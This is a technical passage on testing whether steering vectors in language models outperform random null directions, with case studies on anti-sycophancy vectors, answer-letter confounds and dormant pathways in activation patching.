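The STEERCHECK audit by Luo and colleagues combines most of these precautions in one experiment, so it is a good example of how much a researcher can conclude from null directions. Some rival explanations remain possible even when a vector beats every null direction, and ruling them out requires other kinds of tests.

### One vector against 960 null directions

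The target was a CAA vector against sycophancy at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. The audit had five steps:

1. Fix the statistics, the significance level (0.01) and the off-target KL in advance.
2. Draw 320 isotropic, 320 in-subspace and 320 shuffled-label directions, and find each one's coefficient on neutral prompts.
3. Store a hash (a digital fingerprint) of every direction before looking at any test results, so that nobody can swap directions afterwards.
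4. Steer on 128 test prompts with the target, its exact opposite and every null direction. The score is the logit of the non-sycophantic answer minus that of the sycophantic one.
5. Compare the target with each kind of null on two statistics, its average effect and its seventh-smallest effect.

The target raised the score by 4.23 on average, which is equivalent to multiplying the odds of the non-sycophantic answer by about 69.

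| Null directions | 95th percentile of their average effects | Directions that beat the target | Adjusted p-value | 95th percentile of their cosine with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.02 |
| In-subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.57 |
| Shuffled-label | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 0.88 |

The vector failed the audit overall because it passed only two of the six comparisons. However, the average effect would have passed against all three nulls at the usual 0.05 level, and the four shuffled-label directions that beat the target were all close to it.

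The target vector failed against every null on the seventh-smallest effect, but this is a strange statistic to compare with null directions. A direction with no effect on any prompt would score zero, which is higher than the target's −1.5. The failure shows that the vector's effect is uneven across prompts, not that its average effect is ordinary.

### How the effect changes with the cosine

After the audit, Luo and colleagues rebuilt all 960 null directions from the stored random seed and calculated each one's cosine with the target. The table groups the directions by cosine and leaves out a few groups.

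| Average cosine with the target | Directions | Average effect | Share of the target's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | 31 | −3.40 | −80% |
| −0.49 | 60 | −0.70 | −17% |
| −0.12 | 102 | 1.09 | 26% |
| 0.00 | 374 | 1.23 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 53 | 2.31 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 82 | 3.07 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 63 | 3.60 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 55 | 3.84 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 26 | 4.13 | 97% |
| 1 (the target) | 1 | 4.23 | 100% |

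Directions with a cosine of about 0.3 to the target reached 73% of its effect, compared with 26.5% for the isotropic directions, even though only 9% of their squared length lies along the target. Their average effect was 3.07, while the largest effect of any isotropic direction in the audit was 2.78, so a typical direction in this group would also have passed the isotropic comparison.

In a linear model, a direction with a cosine of 0.3 would have only 30% of the effect, plus or minus whatever its other components contribute. Comparing groups with opposite cosines suggests where the rest comes from. At cosines of 0.49 and −0.49, the effects are 3.60 and −0.70. Half the difference, 2.15, is the part that reverses with the direction. The average, 1.45, is a rise in the score that occurs with either sign.

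The target's opposite had an effect of −3.90, so the same calculation gives the target a reversing part of 4.07. The reversing part is 15% of that value at a cosine of 0.12, 53% at 0.49 and 93% at about 0.89, so it is almost proportional to the cosine, as a linear model predicts. The rise that occurs with either sign is between 1.2 and 1.7 for cosines up to about 0.5, but only 0.17 for the target.

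This calculation is rough because the groups mix three kinds of null and don't contain exact opposites. The result could mean that the target causes little general disruption, or that the score levels off near the top and hides the disruption. Steering with both signs of every null direction would give a cleaner separation, but the audit reversed only the target.

The profile is good evidence that the effect depends on the direction and its sign. Together with the p-values, it also supports the claim that the vector does better than arbitrary directions, including those in the eight dimensions of greatest variation. Neither supports the claim that reducing sycophancy requires this particular direction. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments on two models and five traits. Many geometrically different vectors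 had equivalent effects on behaviour, although they still steered reliably.

Luo and colleagues have measured this profile for only one behaviour, at one layer of one model. They think the most important question they leave open is whether it generalizes.

### Vectors that should pass

Luo and colleagues ran a larger version of the audit to show that a vector can pass it. They used 512 test prompts and 999 null directions of each kind to test their vector for continuing English text in French. They also tested a detoxification vector, which they expected to outperform its null directions by a smaller margin.

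| Model | Vector | Average effect | 26th-smallest of 512 effects | Complete test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | French | 12.5 | 7.17 | Passed |
| Qwen3-14B | Detoxification | 1.12 | −0.29 | Failed |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | French | 1.23 | 0.53 | Passed |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Detoxification | 2.65 | 0.61 | Passed |

The prediction held in both models. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the detoxification vector had the larger average effect, but the French vector beat its null directions by a larger margin.

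None of the three passes held up under a sensitivity analysis, which relaxes the assumption that both signs are equally likely for each pair. The analysis set the parameter Γ to 1.10, which in the usual definition means that the odds of a positive sign can be as high as 1.1 to 1, a probability of 52.4% instead of 50%. If all 512 pairs shared this small bias, it would shift the sum of the signs by about 1.1 standard deviations.

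The French vector in Qwen raised its score by at least 7.17 on all but 25 of the 512 prompts, so it's hard to doubt that it works. It probably failed here mainly because this worst-case analysis is so strict. But the analysis shows that significance at the 0.01 level can depend on exchangeability holding almost exactly, which nobody can check from the data.

### Correcting the user or contradicting the user

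Suppose a vector makes the model contradict whatever the user says. On prompts where the user is wrong, it will look like a vector for honesty. It can also outperform every kind of null direction, because most directions don't make a model contradict the user.

Luo and colleagues tested for this after a less successful study on new data. They had built vectors from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and tested them on 1,024 new items in three models. Steering raised the score by 0.37 in Qwen but lowered it by 0.13 in Gemma. The improvement in accuracy did not pass the test in any of the models.

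The mirrored test used 64 facts from OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, and paired each fact with one user who was wrong and one who was correct. Luo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite and scored each model by its preference among complete answers and by the probabilities it assigned to correct and incorrect continuations. They decided beforehand to allow steering to lower the score for correct users by at most 0.10.

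Steering raised the score for wrong users in all four settings, but in three of them it lowered the score for correct users by 0.13 to 0.29, more than the limit. The damage was clearest in Qwen's continuations, where the model favoured the correct continuation for 22 of the 64 correct users before steering and only 7 afterwards.

Qwen's preference among complete answers was the exception, but the benefit was doubtful. The score on prompts with wrong users rose, but the number of those prompts that the model answered correctly fell from 51 to 50. This setting also failed the null comparisons, with adjusted p-values of 0.009 against isotropic, 0.050 against in-subspace and 0.081 against shuffled-label directions.

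Steering worked better in Qwen than in DeepSeek-V2-Lite on multiple-choice scores, but worse when three human raters judged whether freely written answers stated the correct fact. When users were wrong, steering increased the number of correct responses by 11 out of 64 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite but by only 1 in Qwen. Neither model became less accurate when users were correct. An automatic judge agreed too poorly with the raters to resolve the discrepancy on a larger sample.

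*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) reports the same problem with different prompts. The paper presented Llama 3 8B with both sides of 25 topics, for example with one user who thinks the Earth is flat and another who thinks it is round. A vector built from the difference between disagreeing and agreeing cut agreement by 89% on topics where the model had agreed with both sides. It also cut agreement with well-established facts by 14% to 20%, depending on the calculation.

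The model had agreed with both kinds of statement about equally often, so Buchan concludes that the vector wasn't pushing equally hard towards disagreement everywhere. This doesn't quite follow, because a model can agree with both kinds nearly 100% of the time and still prefer agreement much more strongly for one than the other. An equal push would change its answer about cats and dogs long before its answer about the shape of the Earth.

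*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports a related side effect. A good model should resist unsupported pressure from a user but change its answer when the user provides real evidence. The steering directions for giving in to pressure and for updating on evidence pointed partly the same way, so reducing one behaviour often reduced the other. Removing the overlap helped only modestly.

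The evidence on the other side is weaker than it looks. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports a direction that changes sycophantic agreement while leaving genuine agreement almost unchanged. In its test on a harder dataset, however, only 6.2% of the model's outputs correctly agreed with true claims before steering, so there was little genuine agreement to lose. Kelkar and colleagues checked 16 of Qwen's responses under each of several vectors, eight to true claims and eight to false ones. The correct fact was visible in all 16 responses under their CAA vector, and also under the Skeptic and Judge vectors. But eight true claims are too few to rule out an error rate as high as 31% on such claims.

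### Following the letters

A steering vector can also be specific to an answer letter rather than a concept. Gao and colleagues built CAA vectors from NormBank, a dataset of situations in which a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected. Each pair described the same behaviour in the same setting with one circumstance changed. For example, cooking on a boat was taboo for the engineer and expected for the chef. In the prompts used to build the vectors, A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected.

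They then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters in the test prompts. Suppose a vector pushes from taboo towards expected, and A now means expected, B taboo and C normal. The vector should favour A if it works through meaning, but still favour C if it works through the letters. The table shows averages over four models, after subtracting the effects of random directions of the same length.

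| Meaning of A, B and C in the test | Effect in terms of the original letters | Effect in terms of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The effect on the original letters was at least 3.00 under every assignment, while the effect on meaning was sometimes close to zero or reversed.

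Gao and colleagues also replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3, and changed the order of the rows. The effect depended more on an option's place in its own sequence (third for C, Z and 3) than on the row where it appeared. New symbols weakened the effect but didn't eliminate it.

A stricter null direction wouldn't have revealed this, because the vector did have a highly specific effect, largely tied to a particular letter. Gao and colleagues took the part of each vector that lies along the directions with the most influence on the choice of letter. For comparison, they drew random directions with the activations' covariance and scaled their corresponding parts to the same length. These random parts changed the overall probabilities of the options nearly as much as the vector's part did (0.091 against 0.103 on a measure of divergence). But across the reassigned letters, they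 moved the model towards the original target letter by only 0.009, compared with 0.207 for the vector's part.

Shuffled labels wouldn't have revealed it either, because each meaning always had the same letter in the prompts used to build the vectors.

The problem didn't appear in every experiment. In one of the four models, Qwen2.5-7B, the effect followed meaning more than letters once the symbols and row order also varied. On Social Chemistry 101, a set of judgements about actions, the average effect over the four models followed meaning under all five reassignments. That experiment used different layers and prompts, so the dataset may not explain the difference. A researcher can check whether a vector's effect follows letters or meaning by reassigning the letters in the test, or reduce the risk by using every assignment equally often when building the vector.

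Written answers are a further check because they have no answer letters. Gao and colleagues tested published CAA vectors in two Llama 2 models. The refusal vector made refusal much more likely in multiple-choice questions but had no clear effect on written answers. The sycophancy vector slightly lowered the multiple-choice score (−0.48) but made written answers 1.11 points more sycophantic on a ten-point scale.

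### Dormant pathways

An intervention can produce the right behaviour through a part of the network that normally does nothing. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* for subspace patching, which sets an activation's component along some direction to the value it has on another prompt.

For example, a network might have three hidden units whose values are (x, 0, x) for an input x, and an output equal to twice the second unit plus the third. The output is therefore x. It comes entirely from the third unit, because the second is always zero and the output doesn't depend on the first.

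Suppose x is 1, and a researcher wants the network to behave as if x were 5. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds 2 to each of the first two units, which changes (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, but the third unit, the only one the network normally uses, hasn't changed. The patch works because the first unit differs between the two inputs and the second can affect the output, although neither unit does both.

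Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. The model had to finish a sentence about Mary and John in which John gives milk to someone, so the right answer was "Mary". They used gradient descent to find a direction in one layer's MLP (a block of neurons inside the layer) that seemed to encode which name came first. Patching along it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect later computation, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching the whole MLP slightly increased the preference.

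In one experiment, a search still found an effective direction after the MLP's weights were replaced with random ones. This control is more useful than a random direction because it repeats the whole search in a place where the model can't have learned the feature.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion, though Geiger is an author of both papers. The MLP direction changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, which they consider a failure to find anything. They also argue that the diagnostic rejects good directions. In the tiny network, the third unit is clearly the right place to patch, but removing the part of that direction that doesn't affect the output changes the patch's result from 5 to 1.8.

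After that calculation, the remaining part of the direction has a length below 1. Rescaling it, as in an ordinary patch, brings the output back to 5, but the same is true of the dormant direction. Without rescaling, the dormant direction gives 2.6, so it looks better than the good one. Either way, the diagnostic doesn't pick out the right direction in this network. Wu and colleagues are right about its limits, but the tiny network shows that a patch can have exactly the intended effect without using the normal pathway.

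Both groups found a much better direction in the residual stream, and patching along it changed the answer on 70% to 75% of prompts. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream safer because everything the model computes at a layer has to pass through it, whereas information can bypass an MLP. This is reassuring because most steering is done in the residual stream.

Steering in the residual stream can still push activations outside their normal range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) found that common interventions, including ones based on a difference of means, often do this. The paper also constructs a small network that assigns an input to class A if any of three units is active. The third unit is never active on natural inputs. Adding the average difference between the classes changed both class B examples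 to class A, but one changed only because the third unit became active.

This example is artificial, and Grant and colleagues stress that leaving the normal range is often harmless. They haven't shown how often dormant units explain steering effects in real language models. Null directions can't rule out that explanation, because a target direction that activates a dormant unit may have a larger effect than every null direction. A more informative check is to insert an activation from a prompt on which the model shows the behaviour naturally, as Shih and colleagues did with function vectors.
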